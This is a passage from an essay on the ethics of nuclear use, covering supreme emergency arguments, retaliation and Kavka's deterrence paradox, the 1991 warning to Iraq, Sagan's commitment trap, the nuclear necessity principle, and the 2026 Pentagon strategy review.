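None of them would accept the loss of a province or of vital interests as grounds for using nuclear weapons, though several nuclear-armed states name these as possible grounds. Primoratz's threshold is the easiest to defend, because it ties the exception to people's lives rather than a government's independence. His demand for strong evidence matters even more, since leaders can seldom know during a war that killing civilians will make the enemy stop.

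### Immunity without exceptions

Some critics think that any threshold is a mistake. Stephen Nathanson, an American philosopher, argues that people in danger nearly always see their own emergency as supreme. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans felt that their civilisation was under threat, and Osama bin Laden's supporters probably felt the same about theirs. Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, adds that Walzer contradicts himself by condemning all terrorism but accepting the early British raids, which fit the definition of terrorism because they killed civilians for a political purpose. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady asks why only states should have the exception. He argues that if rebel groups may claim it too, it will no longer be rare, and he would rather give it to nobody.

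Walzer later conceded that terrorism by a group without a state might be justified to prevent genocide, though he denied that any recent terrorists faced such a threat. In *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, Lund (2011) defends Walzer more broadly, arguing that the exception is tightly limited and fits Walzer's belief that moral values are plural. Primoratz answers the worry about a slippery slope by pointing out that we would have to tell a people facing extermination to accept it because, if they broke the rule, others would later break it without good reason. He doubts that this would be a good reason for them to die.

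Primoratz's reply is strong when the danger is extermination and the exception would save the people facing it. It is less persuasive about nuclear weapons, because later abuses of the exception might also harm millions of people.

Bellamy wants to keep the rule against targeting civilians but let states in a supreme emergency accept far more unintended civilian deaths than usual when they attack important military targets. He rules out weapons of mass destruction against populated areas but would perhaps allow small nuclear devices against concentrations of enemy troops. He admits that he can't prove his approach would save more civilians than Walzer's exception.

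Walzer's position depends on the difference between intending deaths and merely foreseeing them, and Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, thinks he puts too much weight on it. Neu argues that leaders already face a supreme emergency if they have moral reasons to do something that they know will kill innocent people. This objection is hard to dismiss when the weapon is nuclear. A general who destroys a barracks and knowingly kills 50,000 people around it can say that he didn't intend their deaths, but that doesn't make the attack proportionate.

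The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe took the absolute position when she opposed Oxford's decision to give Truman an honorary degree. "Choosing to kill the innocent as a means to your ends is always murder", she wrote. On this view, a government must not commit murder even to survive. Kenny, quoted by Bass, says that we should not even ask what good a policy will do if it involves genocide or murder.

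Catholic teaching applies the same principle but took longer to reject deterrence. In 1983 the American bishops declared it wrong to intend to kill innocent people as part of a strategy for preventing nuclear war. They still gave deterrence a "strictly conditional acceptance" as a step towards disarmament, as Sagan recounts in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*. Pope John Paul II also treated it as temporary. Pope Francis later called for an outright ban on nuclear weapons, and in Hiroshima in 2019 he said it was immoral to possess them as well as to use them.

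Anscombe's principle is an absolute ban on murder, and it covers nuclear weapons only when they are used to commit it. It rules out the firebombing of Tokyo as firmly as the bombing of Hiroshima, but not the sinking of a warship with a nuclear depth charge. It also implies that if a people could prevent its extermination only by killing enemy civilians, its leaders would have to let it die. Walzer rejects that implication in his fifth premise, while Bellamy denies that leaders ever face such a choice, because he thinks they always have better options. Bellamy's claim is about military history and may not hold for every future war.

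### May the enemy claim it too?

Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether "our enemies" could also invoke the exception. Walzer and Rawls had in mind societies worth defending against something like Nazism, but a danger of massacre is just as real to a dictator's subjects. Bellamy observes that Serbs in Bosnia and Kosovo could have used the argument in the 1990s because many of them believed that defeat would bring massacre and expulsion, though he finds their case implausible.

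Denying the exception to unjust states wouldn't help much in practice, since few governments think they are unjust. But allowing it to every state creates a special problem with nuclear weapons. If one state destroys a city to avoid extermination, its enemy has grounds to fear extermination too and can claim the same exception, so each use could create the conditions for another.

Waldron replies that Walzer was thinking aloud about what ought to happen when the stakes are so high that the usual restraints stop being workable, not proposing a change to the laws of war. This reading removes the worry about a legal loophole that every state could use. It also means that a government can't cite Walzer as having given it permission in advance.

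### One weapon and two targets

Imagine a small state whose army has collapsed. An invader without nuclear weapons will reach the capital in two days, and no ally is coming. The state has one nuclear bomb, about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It can use the bomb against the invading army or one of the invader's cities.

The danger is close, so gravity is the condition most likely to fail first. If the invader wants to annex the country and replace its government, Shue and Primoratz would forbid the attack on the city. Walzer's loosest wording might allow it, but his insistence on a horror beyond ordinary defeat suggests he would forbid it too. Most conquests in history would not meet the gravity condition.

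Now suppose the invader has been killing everyone in the towns it captures. This meets the gravity condition, but the attack on the city fails the requirement that there be no other means, because the government could attack the army instead. If the army is concentrated in open country, a strike on it doesn't need Walzer's exception. It would still have to satisfy the ordinary rules on proportionality, and fallout might land on the small state's own people.

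Bombing the city becomes a serious option only if the army has spread out too much for one bomb to stop it. Destroying the city would stop the army only if the invader's leaders gave up for fear of another bomb, which the small state doesn't have. The small state could bluff, but if the invader knows there is no second bomb, the attack removes the invader's main reason for caution and gives it a reason for revenge. Walzer might still permit the gamble, but Primoratz would not, because the government has no strong reason to believe that killing the city's people will save its own.

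If the invader can retaliate with nuclear weapons, the first problem with striking either target is the chance of success. Even a strike on the army could get the capital destroyed. Sandin (2009), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, points out that even in an emergency, Walzer does not permit an action that would bring about a worse disaster. A state facing occupation would break that limit if it provoked its own annihilation. A state already facing extermination has less to lose, but retaliation could kill people who might otherwise have escaped, and fallout could kill people in neighbouring countries.

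### Threats to humanity

A supreme emergency can arise without an enemy. Sandin notes that an asteroid could kill more people than any known weapon, but he doubts that protection against such threats would usually require anything that morality forbids. For example, using a nuclear explosion to push an asteroid off course would override nobody's rights if it killed nobody, so even Anscombe could accept it without making an exception. If the taboo is only against using nuclear weapons on people, it doesn't forbid the explosion. Anyone who still opposes it must either object to the explosive itself or fear that a state would use planetary defence as a pretext for keeping or testing warheads. The moral problem would return if the explosion might shift the impact from one country to another, because the people in its new path would be innocent.

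## Retaliation for nuclear, chemical and biological attacks

Retaliation for a nuclear attack is the most widely accepted of the exceptions. It doesn't break the taboo Tannenwald describes, and even China and India plan for it. But once a nuclear attack has happened, the threat of retaliation has failed to deter it, so carrying out the threat needs some other purpose.

### What retaliation could still achieve

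The victims of such an attack may want to punish the people responsible. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, derives the right of self-defence from the principle that if someone knowingly and wrongfully forces others to choose between harming the wrongdoer and being harmed themselves, they may let the harm fall on the wrongdoer. Farrell thinks the same principle justifies some violence to deter attacks. It could support killing the leaders who ordered a nuclear attack, but it doesn't support killing the residents of their cities, who didn't force that choice on anyone.

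Retaliation might also stop further strikes. Suppose an attacker has fired two missiles and has fifty left. Destroying the launchers could save millions of lives, and so could a limited strike that persuaded the attacker's leaders to give up. Of the reasons for retaliating, this is the one most likely to still apply after deterrence has failed. But as with a lawful reprisal, it no longer applies once the attacker has nothing left to fire, and retaliating may provoke the strikes it is meant to prevent.

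Finally, a state may retaliate so that other enemies go on believing its threats. This makes sense only if the state survives with weapons left and enemies to deter. Even then, a conventional war that destroyed the attacker's government would also show that the attacker had gained less than it lost. Destroying a city for this reason also means killing people in one country to deter the leaders of another.

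There may be a good case for answering a limited attack with a nuclear strike on forces that would otherwise attack again, but there is very little case for destroying the attacker's cities after an all-out attack.

### Kavka's paradox

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asks whether it can be right to intend retaliation that would be wrong to carry out. He imagines a superpower whose only reliable protection against nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. Its leaders have to mean the threat, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. They also know that after a surprise attack they would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would punish the attackers and keep them from dominating the postwar world, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

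Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would kill 50 million people and retaliation would kill another 50 million. If the leaders don't intend to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 20 per cent, so the expected number of deaths is 10 million. If they do intend to, the chance falls to 1 per cent, and the expected number is 1 per cent of 100 million, or 1 million. Forming the intention is therefore much safer. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating kills 50 million more people and saves nobody.

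Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts what he called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that intending to do what you know is wrong is itself wrong. The principle is very plausible in ordinary life. A man who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes. Kavka replied that a deterrent intention is unusual because people form it so that they never have to act on it. It also changes how other people behave, which the principle doesn't account for.

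He also argued that a rational and good leader could not form the intention to retaliate, since nobody can rationally intend something while recognising conclusive reasons against it. To form it, the leader might have to become a worse person, for instance by learning to value revenge over innocent lives, and he concluded that it could be right to try. By the same reasoning, it could be wrong for a vengeful leader to reform.

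One way to avoid the problem is to bluff. Finkelstein argues in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* that a commander may threaten disproportionate retaliation even though carrying it out would ordinarily be wrong. Someone who makes a threat need not intend to carry it out. Kavka accepted that bluffing usually works well enough, so few real situations would fit his description. Nuclear deterrence may be one of them, because a government is a group of people, who would find it hard to keep a bluff secret.

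Other philosophers, including Kenny, have used the Wrongful Intentions Principle to condemn nuclear deterrence outright. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan also opposes deterrence but rejects this argument. In *Devil's Bargains*, David Lewis praises Kavka for separating the paradoxical cases from the rest, and adds that forming the intention might be wrong for independent reasons, such as that it is too risky or unlikely to succeed.

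Kavka's argument is a good reply to people who condemn deterrence for its intentions alone. However, it does not show that using nuclear weapons is permissible, because one of its premises is that retaliating would be wrong.

### The case for threatening a nuclear reply to other attacks

A nuclear reply to a chemical or biological attack would be first use, so it needs a separate defence. The usual argument is that the United States has renounced chemical and biological weapons and can't retaliate in kind. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, reports that supporters of this argument believe only a nuclear threat is strong enough to deter hostile states that have such weapons.

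Since the 1990s, American officials have favoured "calculated ambiguity", promising a devastating response without saying whether it would be nuclear. Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is supposed to deter attackers, and officials often cite the Gulf War as proof.

### The 1991 warning to Iraq

Iraq had often used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and by January 1991 it also had biological weapons. On 9 January James Baker, the US Secretary of State, met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Baker told him that if Iraq used such weapons, Americans would "demand vengeance" and the United States would aim to eliminate the Iraqi regime. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that a nuclear reply was possible. President Bush had already ruled one out.

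Baker also brought a letter from Bush to Saddam Hussein. Its text, in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter* (1991), warns of "a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, destroying Kuwait's oil fields or attacking the coalition through terrorism. Aziz refused to accept the letter, complaining that it didn't address Saddam with proper respect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Eases Up on Timing for a Full Pullout*.

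Iraq then lost the war without using chemical or biological weapons against the coalition or Israel. General Wafic al-Samarrai, who headed Iraqi military intelligence, said later that he and others had told Saddam the Americans would respond with nuclear weapons. In 1995 Iraqi officials gave United Nations inspectors a similar explanation. The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* also concludes that the threat worked, and quotes Baker's claim that Saddam recalled the substance of the warning when interrogators asked why he had held back.

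Sagan distrusts the Iraqi officials' accounts because presenting Iraq as a victim of nuclear threats could win it sympathy abroad. At home, saying that Saddam had spared his people a nuclear attack sounded better than saying he had feared for himself. Iraq also ordered terrorist attacks and set fire to the oil fields, two of the three acts that Bush had threatened to punish severely.

Evidence that emerged after the American invasion of 2003 weakens the case further. Buch and Sagan (2013) report in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* that Saddam told interrogators he hadn't known Baker's threats concerned chemical weapons, which is hard to reconcile with Baker's account. On a recording from mid-January 1991, days after the Geneva meeting, Saddam told his commanders to have chemical and biological weapons ready for Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities", but to use them only in case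 of "great necessity". He later said that Iraq had held back because its sovereignty was not under threat. He also cited world opinion, asking an interviewer whether people thought Iraq was mad, according to Salon's *Do you think we are mad?* (2004).

David Palkki, who worked with the captured records, found that Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons even if Iraq did not use its chemical ones. He reports in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) that the regime rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad. Saddam's fear was real, but his belief that Iraq might be attacked anyway weakens the argument for the threat, because a threat gives an enemy a reason for restraint only if the enemy expects restraint to bring safety. Palkki concludes that deterrence succeeded, though for several reasons. Golov's *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (2013) gives American and Israeli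 deterrence only a minor part in Iraq's restraint. Golov warns that the records are incomplete, because Saddam told his staff not to document secret weapons work and had a committee erase what existed.

In March 1991, after the ceasefire, Saddam's forces dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin on Iraqi rebels. They avoided mustard gas because coalition troops still in the country might have detected it. Saddam was evidently willing to use chemical weapons when his rule was in danger, though he wanted to avoid getting caught. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the American-led Iraq Survey Group's report, he also believed that his weapons had stopped the coalition from going beyond Kuwait. Each side could therefore see the war as proof that its threats had worked. The evidence doesn't show that the nuclear part of the American warning deterred him.

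### Biological weapons and cyber attacks

Sagan finds it hard to imagine a chemical attack harmful enough to warrant a nuclear reply, because the expected casualties are relatively low. A biological attack on a city could kill many more people, and some diseases would spread far beyond it. These dangers are the main reason for singling out biological weapons, as Obama's government did in 2010 when it reserved the right to revise its promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states.

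Biological attacks are also hard to deter, because they can pass for natural outbreaks. An attacker who doesn't expect to be identified has little reason to fear retaliation, however severe.

Large cyber attacks raise the same difficulty, and their harm is harder to measure. A long power cut could kill hospital patients and leave cities without clean water, but engineers can restore power, and a nuclear strike in reply would probably kill far more people. An attack on the computers that control nuclear forces is more serious, because the government attacked might take it for the start of a nuclear war and fear losing the ability to retaliate. But its warning systems would be damaged when it decided how to respond, and it might mistake spying for sabotage.

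### The commitment trap

Sagan's main objection to nuclear threats is that enemies might believe them. An enemy judging whether a president would use nuclear weapons can consider the interests at stake, the risk of counter-retaliation, the president's character and how the world would react. Announcing a threat doesn't change these factors much, but it makes backing down harder because the president's reputation and the country's depend on keeping the commitment. In what Sagan calls the commitment trap, the threat deters an attack by making a nuclear response more likely if the attack comes anyway.

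His best historical example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that it had done so, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care". Because he had said otherwise, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. The episode shows that even a vague warning can make a leader feel obliged to act, but not that a leader would feel obliged to use nuclear weapons, since Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

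The size of the problem depends on how much the threat changes each probability. These numbers are purely illustrative:

| | No nuclear threat | Nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a chemical attack | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of a nuclear reply to an attack | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of nuclear use | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The chance of nuclear use is the product of the two numbers above it. In a thousand such crises, the threat would prevent 40 chemical attacks and cause 11 additional nuclear strikes. The threat is worth making only if a nuclear strike is less than about 3.6 times as bad as a chemical attack (40 divided by 11). The threat would have to cut the chance of an attack to 0.5 per cent to avoid raising the chance of nuclear use.

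In *Responding to Chemical and Biological Threats*, Sagan makes this trade-off the central question for American policy. The answer could differ for biological weapons. If an attack would kill 100,000 people and the nuclear reply would hit a remote military base, threatening nuclear retaliation might be worth the risk on these numbers, at least if we ignore the strike's effect on restraint in the later use of nuclear weapons.

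Ambiguity about nuclear retaliation should leave a president room to back down, but officials find it hard to stay ambiguous. In 1998 General Eugene Habiger, who commanded American strategic nuclear forces, told reporters it was now policy that nuclear weapons "will be used" if rogue states used weapons of mass destruction. He misstated the policy, but an enemy or ally who read his words could still have taken them as a commitment.

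Nuclear threats might make some chemical attacks more likely. A dictator who fears a nuclear strike on the capital may authorise officers elsewhere to retaliate without further orders. Saddam Hussein said in 1990 that he had done this in case Israel attacked. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington whether it was nuclear. An Iraqi officer who suspected the same and had authority to fire chemical missiles might have done so.

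### Testing the trap

Researchers later tested part of Sagan's argument in a survey experiment with 1,001 American adults. Each participant read a post by a fictional President Smith about an imminent North Korean chemical attack. Depending on the version, Smith made no threat, promised an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options open, or threatened to use the nuclear arsenal. Participants then read that North Korea had killed 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American soldiers on Okinawa, and that Smith had ordered either a nuclear or a non-nuclear strike in reply.

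When Smith chose the non-nuclear strike after making a vague threat, participants approved of him about as much as when he had made no threat. They approved of him significantly less when he chose it after explicitly threatening nuclear use. After a vague threat, they preferred the non-nuclear strike to the nuclear one, and neither kind of threat increased their support for using nuclear weapons.

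One possible explanation is that people missed the nuclear hint in the vague threat. The researchers asked another 151 people how likely various responses were, and found no statistically significant difference between the two threats in how likely nuclear use seemed. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

The results are evidence against the idea that American voters would push a president to use nuclear weapons after an ambiguous threat. They don't show whether presidents would feel that pressure anyway, as Kennedy did, or would worry more about allies and enemies than about voters. The political scientist Susan Martin had already given a reason to doubt that concern about allies and enemies would push a president to use nuclear weapons. In her exchange with Sagan, she argued that a state damages its reputation by failing to punish an attack, not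 by punishing it with other weapons.

### Objections and replies

Sagan wants the United States to promise "certain, swift, and devastating" conventional retaliation instead. It could also threaten to overthrow the attacker's government or put its leaders on trial. He admits that this would weaken deterrence somewhat, but he thinks it would do so least for the worst attacks, because anyone planning to kill thousands of people with a disease would fear a nuclear reply regardless of stated American policy. His argument, like the one for no first use, is much stronger for the United States than for Pakistan.

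Uncertainty about who is responsible is another reason for caution. Iran and Iraq were enemies of both each other and the United States, so either might have carried out a biological attack on Americans and tried to frame the other. Supporters of a nuclear threat can answer that every kind of retaliation needs an identified culprit, and that a government can wait for good evidence. But a mistaken nuclear strike would be much worse than a mistaken air raid, and waiting gives the attacker time to strike again, which undermines the best reason for retaliating.

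Critics also argue that nuclear threats make nuclear weapons look more useful to other countries. The arms control lawyer George Bunn asked how anyone could persuade weaker countries that they don't need nuclear weapons if the strongest conventional power insists that it needs them against chemical attack. Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official, replied that governments seek nuclear weapons because of their own ambitions and their neighbours' programmes. Sagan points out that people who take Miller's view also expect American threats to strongly influence governments considering a chemical attack, and it is unclear why the same threats should have no effect on governments considering a nuclear programme.

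There is a little evidence that American nuclear threats influence other countries' decisions about acquiring nuclear weapons. During the Gulf War, Rajiv Gandhi, who led India's Congress Party, publicly supported testing and deploying Indian nuclear weapons for the first time, but only if the United States used its own. The United States did not, and India tested its weapons in 1998 anyway, so the American threats were at most one influence among several.

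## Limited strikes on military targets and whether they would stay limited

The arguments for nuclear use in an emergency or in retaliation are hard to defend when the targets are cities, because many civilians would die. A strike on a fleet, an army in the desert or a remote bunker might kill few civilians or none, which makes limited use the easiest of the three exceptions to defend in theory. But this argument assumes that the war would stay limited after the strike, and no war has tested that assumption.

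### A small bomb on a remote target

Paul Ramsey, the theologian who wanted to confine deterrence to military targets, worked out the moral argument for such strikes in the 1960s. He held that discrimination depends on what the attacker aims at and intends, not on the power of the weapon. If a commander aims a nuclear weapon at a missile base and people in a nearby village die, the attack can still be discriminate, as long as their deaths are not part of the plan. Their deaths matter for proportionality instead, and a lower yield or a more remote target makes that test easier to pass. Ramsey concluded that nuclear war against military forces could be just but destroying a city never could.

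On this view, nuclear explosions are not morally special. A 0.3-kiloton bomb dropped on warships in mid-ocean could kill fewer civilians than a week of conventional air raids near a town, so anyone who accepts the air raids needs a reason other than civilian deaths to reject the bomb.

A strike small enough to spare civilians may not achieve much. In 1946 the US Navy exploded a bomb about as powerful as the Nagasaki one over dozens of empty ships at Bikini Atoll. Only five sank, though radiation would have killed many sailors had they been aboard. Before the Gulf War, General Powell had officers study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops in the desert. He wrote in his memoirs that seriously damaging a single dispersed division would have taken many small nuclear weapons.

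A nuclear explosion has an advantage against deeply buried bunkers because it can send a crushing shock through the ground. But no bomb can burrow deep enough to contain the explosion, so the blast throws radioactive soil into the air. The US National Research Council estimated in 2005 that such an attack in a remote area could kill from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of people, depending on the weapon's yield and the wind.

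### The nuclear necessity principle

Lewis and Sagan (2016), in *The Nuclear Necessity Principle*, call the ship at sea and the isolated desert target "mostly imaginary scenarios", far from what planners work on. They propose a stricter rule for the targets planners do consider, under which the United States would promise not to use a nuclear weapon against anything that a conventional weapon could reliably destroy.

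American planners already accept discrimination and proportionality, but Lewis and Sagan think these principles restrain them very little. One reason is that the definition of a military target has widened. A 2013 manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff included civilian airports and other objects that the enemy might later use for military purposes, as well as industries that merely sustain a war effort. In the 1970s the Nixon administration said it did not target the Soviet population "per se", but its planners aimed more weapons at Soviet industry, reportedly including fertiliser factories, whose destruction would have starved the population.

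Proportionality is also easy to satisfy when the stakes are high. If a planner expects a strike to save American cities from nuclear attack, almost any number of foreign deaths can look acceptable. The necessity principle is harder to satisfy by pointing to high stakes, because whether a conventional bomb could destroy a radar station is mostly a technical question. If a government still wants to use a nuclear bomb when a conventional one would work, Lewis and Sagan suspect that its real aim is to terrify civilians.

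They find a precedent in a Japanese court case. Ryuichi Shimoda, who lost five children in the atomic bombings, sued the Japanese government along with other survivors. In 1963 the Tokyo District Court refused them damages but held that the bombings had been illegal, because no military necessity justified bombing undefended cities indiscriminately. The court recognised that both cities contained legitimate targets, but found the means of attacking them unlawful.

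The principle would remove most targets from American nuclear plans. Deeply buried bunkers are the main targets that might remain, and Lewis and Sagan doubt that even these require nuclear weapons. Many bunkers depend on secrecy as much as on depth, and once found, they may have weak points such as their ventilation. Others are too deep for any weapon to destroy. Sagan later tightened the principle to cover any target that conventional weapons could destroy "or neutralize", so sealing a bunker's entrances might be enough. In *The Rule of Law and the Role of Strategy in U.S. Nuclear Doctrine*, Sagan and Weiner (2021) would also spare political leaders unless they are in the military chain of command or directly take part in the fighting.

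Lewis and Sagan acknowledge that the rule might require much more spending on conventional forces, or encourage the United States to build new low-yield weapons for the few targets left. They also acknowledge that prohibiting some strikes would appear to permit the others. The word "reliably" is a further problem, because a commander who is losing a war may decide that a conventional attack has too little chance of working, or would take too long.

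These problems are manageable, and the principle is hard to object to as a minimum, since few people would openly defend using a nuclear weapon where a conventional one would do. But meeting it is not enough to justify a strike, because a target that only a nuclear weapon can destroy may still not be worth the risk of nuclear war.

### Why strategists want limited options

Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, argued for smaller nuclear strikes in *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options*, an essay from the Obama years. If the United States could use its nuclear weapons only in a massive attack, he reasoned, using them in a limited war would be irrational, because the enemy would retaliate on the same scale. The threat would therefore not be credible, and the enemy could safely ignore it. But a president might actually order a small strike in proportion to the stakes, so threatening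 one should deter more effectively.

The problem is worst where the United States has promised to defend others. Colby asked whether Americans would invite nuclear attacks on their own cities over a Baltic state or Taiwan. If allies concluded that Americans would not, they might accommodate Russia or China.

He saw two uses for limited options. One was to keep a conventional war from turning nuclear, by showing an enemy tempted to use a few nuclear weapons that the United States could answer in kind. The other was to make up for conventional weakness. If China were winning a war in the western Pacific, for example, a limited nuclear strike might persuade its leaders that continuing the war was too dangerous. The strike would have to do enough damage to persuade them without provoking an all-out reply, and it would carry an implied threat of further strikes.

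Colby even thought that a nuclear strike could be the more restrained choice. A losing side might otherwise use conventional weapons to bomb the enemy's leaders or nuclear command posts, which the enemy could see as an attempt to destroy it. His example is the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli leaders reportedly discussed using nuclear weapons and attacking the Soviet aircraft that were supplying the Arab armies. Colby argued that if Arab forces had broken into Israel itself, a nuclear explosion away from the battlefield, or a nuclear strike on Arab troops, might have been less dangerous than attacking the Soviet aircraft. That may be true, but either act would have been very dangerous.

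Colby's theory conflicts with the necessity principle. He wrote that the United States could hit a less important target because the shock of nuclear use could partly make up for the target's lower value. That shock is a reason to use a nuclear weapon even where a conventional one would destroy the target, which is what Lewis and Sagan want to forbid. A strike meant to send a message is also harder to justify by Ramsey's argument, because most of its benefit comes from fear rather than military damage.

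Colby also set a moral limit, writing in a footnote that running such risks would be defensible only after nuclear use or after non-nuclear attacks that caused massive loss of life. This limit is hard to reconcile with his second use for limited options, because a country can lose a conventional war, or an ally's territory, without losing lives on that scale.

### The Pentagon review of 2026

Colby can now act on these ideas. In March 2026 the Pentagon announced a review of its nuclear strategy. Colby leads it with Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, and the two previewed the results at a conference in Omaha on 5 August. According to the Arms Control Association, Colby said the review would look for limited options "that advantage us and stand the chance of favorably managing escalation". These options would probably require more kinds of tactical weapons.

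The United States has the B61-12 bomb and the W76-2, a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched missiles. An air-launched cruise missile with an adjustable yield is entering full production, and the Navy plans to have a nuclear cruise missile at sea by 2032. A Senate committee has recommended new ground-launched and air-launched weapons.

The review may also scale back plans for damage limitation, which means destroying as many of the enemy's nuclear weapons as possible before they can reach the United States. Colby said that because China has nuclear weapons too, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". He told the same conference that he worried less about a surprise attack on the United States than about a regional war in which somebody used nuclear weapons locally, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). One side,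 with very little time to decide, might mistake a military move for the start of a total attack.

Colby had explained the thinking in a speech in May, published as *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (2026). He wants American and allied forces to stop an invader from seizing and holding territory, so that the invader has to either accept failure or escalate. He calls this "favorable escalation management". If the defence fails, the United States has to make that choice instead, and he thinks American leaders should never be in that position.

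The speech also contains a good argument against relying on limited nuclear strikes. Colby warned that trying to win by inflicting pain invites the enemy to do the same to Americans, and that the side with more at stake usually endures it longer. In a war over Taiwan, that side would probably be China. He still allowed for "selective" punishment to make an enemy stop fighting, but only on top of a successful defence. Using nuclear weapons to rescue a failed defence, as he had considered in his earlier essay, would put the United States in a contest of endurance from the weaker position.

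Critics have attacked the review from opposite directions. Supporters of a larger arsenal think threats of limited strikes are credible only if the United States would also win an all-out nuclear war, because an enemy who expected to do well in such a war would have less reason to back down. One congressional staffer told NBC News it was hard to imagine a study further from President Trump's promise to make the nuclear deterrent "great again".

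Arms control groups welcome the retreat from damage limitation but oppose the new weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that plans to destroy Russian or Chinese missiles encourage those countries to launch them early in a crisis rather than lose them, and that more tactical options increase the risk of nuclear war. The association's later newsletter points out that officials justified the weapons mainly as a way to answer an enemy's tactical nuclear strikes, but gave no assurance that the United States would not fire first.

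Joe Cirincione, a longtime critic of American nuclear policy, fears that the new weapons would make it easier for a president to start a nuclear war. In *Pentagon's secret plan* (2026), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article reposted by the website nuclear-news, he recalls that the United States once had nuclear artillery, torpedoes and even a nuclear bazooka, and that President George H. W. Bush got rid of thousands of tactical weapons in 1991. He also objects that the Pentagon doesn't intend to publish the review. Colby replies that more options don't oblige a president to use any of them. That is true, but having an option can still influence a person, and surveys have found that offering a smaller nuclear strike raises support for nuclear use.

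The case for new weapons depends on what the existing ones lack. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that favours a stronger nuclear force, argues that an arsenal capable of massive retaliation may still fall short if it has no credible regional options. But the United States already has regional options, including the B61-12 bomb and the W76-2 warhead. Advocates of new weapons need to show that an enemy who doubts an American president would use either of these would believe the president would use a new cruise missile. Faster delivery or a better chance of getting past air defences might make some difference, but a new missile wouldn't change the main reason for doubt, which is what would happen after the explosion.

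### Does Russia plan to "escalate to de-escalate"?

American supporters of low-yield weapons often argue that if Russia were losing a conventional war with NATO, or had seized territory and wanted to keep it, it would fire one or a few nuclear weapons to frighten NATO into ending the fight. They call this "escalate to de-escalate". The Trump administration used the idea in 2018 to justify the low-yield W76-2 warhead, arguing that Russia might otherwise think the United States had no suitable reply.

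The phrase "escalate to de-escalate" has never appeared in Russia's published doctrine, but the idea has some basis. In 1999 Russian officers wrote in a military journal about using limited nuclear strikes to end a conflict, and a large exercise that year simulated such strikes. Russia's deterrence policies of 2020 and 2024 both refer to stopping a conflict from escalating and ending it on terms acceptable to Russia. In 2024 the Financial Times reported on leaked Russian military files from 2008 to 2014 that discussed using tactical nuclear weapons after heavy losses, such as the loss of a fifth of Russia's ballistic missile submarines.

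Krepon (2018), in *Weapons of Last Resort*, doubted that Russia had such a doctrine. He saw little sign that Russian officers shared the American idea that escalation moves in neat steps that both sides can control together. That October, President Putin had said that Russia would launch only after confirming an incoming attack and had "no provision for a pre-emptive strike". Krepon acknowledged that Putin might have been disingenuous or speaking loosely. Putin's words contradicted Russia's written doctrine, which allowed first use then and allows it more broadly now.

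The two sides may partly be arguing about different plans. There is fairly good evidence that the Russian military has prepared for limited nuclear use to avoid a disastrous defeat. There is much less evidence that it plans to seize territory and then use a nuclear weapon to keep it. Leaders facing disaster might use nuclear weapons regardless of which weapons NATO had, while leaders hoping for an easy victory might give up the plan if they expected a nuclear reply. The American low-yield weapons are therefore most useful for deterring the less likely plan.

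Putin's intentions in a real crisis are even harder to judge. Bunn notes that in 2022 American agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive never did, so the estimate was never tested. Fiona Cunningham and Kristin Ven Bruusgaard (2026), in *The Risks of Getting Russian and Chinese Nuclear Strategy Wrong*, warn that misjudging when Russia or China would strike first is itself dangerous.

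### How the limits could fail

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, did much to develop the idea that governments can control a nuclear war. In *On Escalation* (1965) he described a ladder of 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to "spasm" war, in which both sides fire everything they have. More than half of the rungs come after the first use of nuclear weapons in war. Kahn wanted to show that even then leaders could stop, bargain or go back down the ladder. Strategists say a country has escalation dominance if it would do better than its opponent at the next rung, which gives the opponent a reason to give in.

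Schelling agreed that wars could stay limited, but only within limits that both sides recognise, such as "no nuclear weapons". Enemies can't usually negotiate a new limit during a battle, so once one side has used nuclear weapons, each has to guess where the other will stop. One side may think it has kept to a limit by hitting only ships, while the other cares more about the number of weapons or whose territory they land on.

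Several former American officials have doubted that nuclear use would stay limited. George Shultz, Secretary of State under Ronald Reagan, said, "You use a small one, then you go to a bigger one." James Mattis, then Secretary of Defense, said that any nuclear weapon "used at any time is a strategic game changer", although his department was about to introduce the W76-2, a low-yield warhead.

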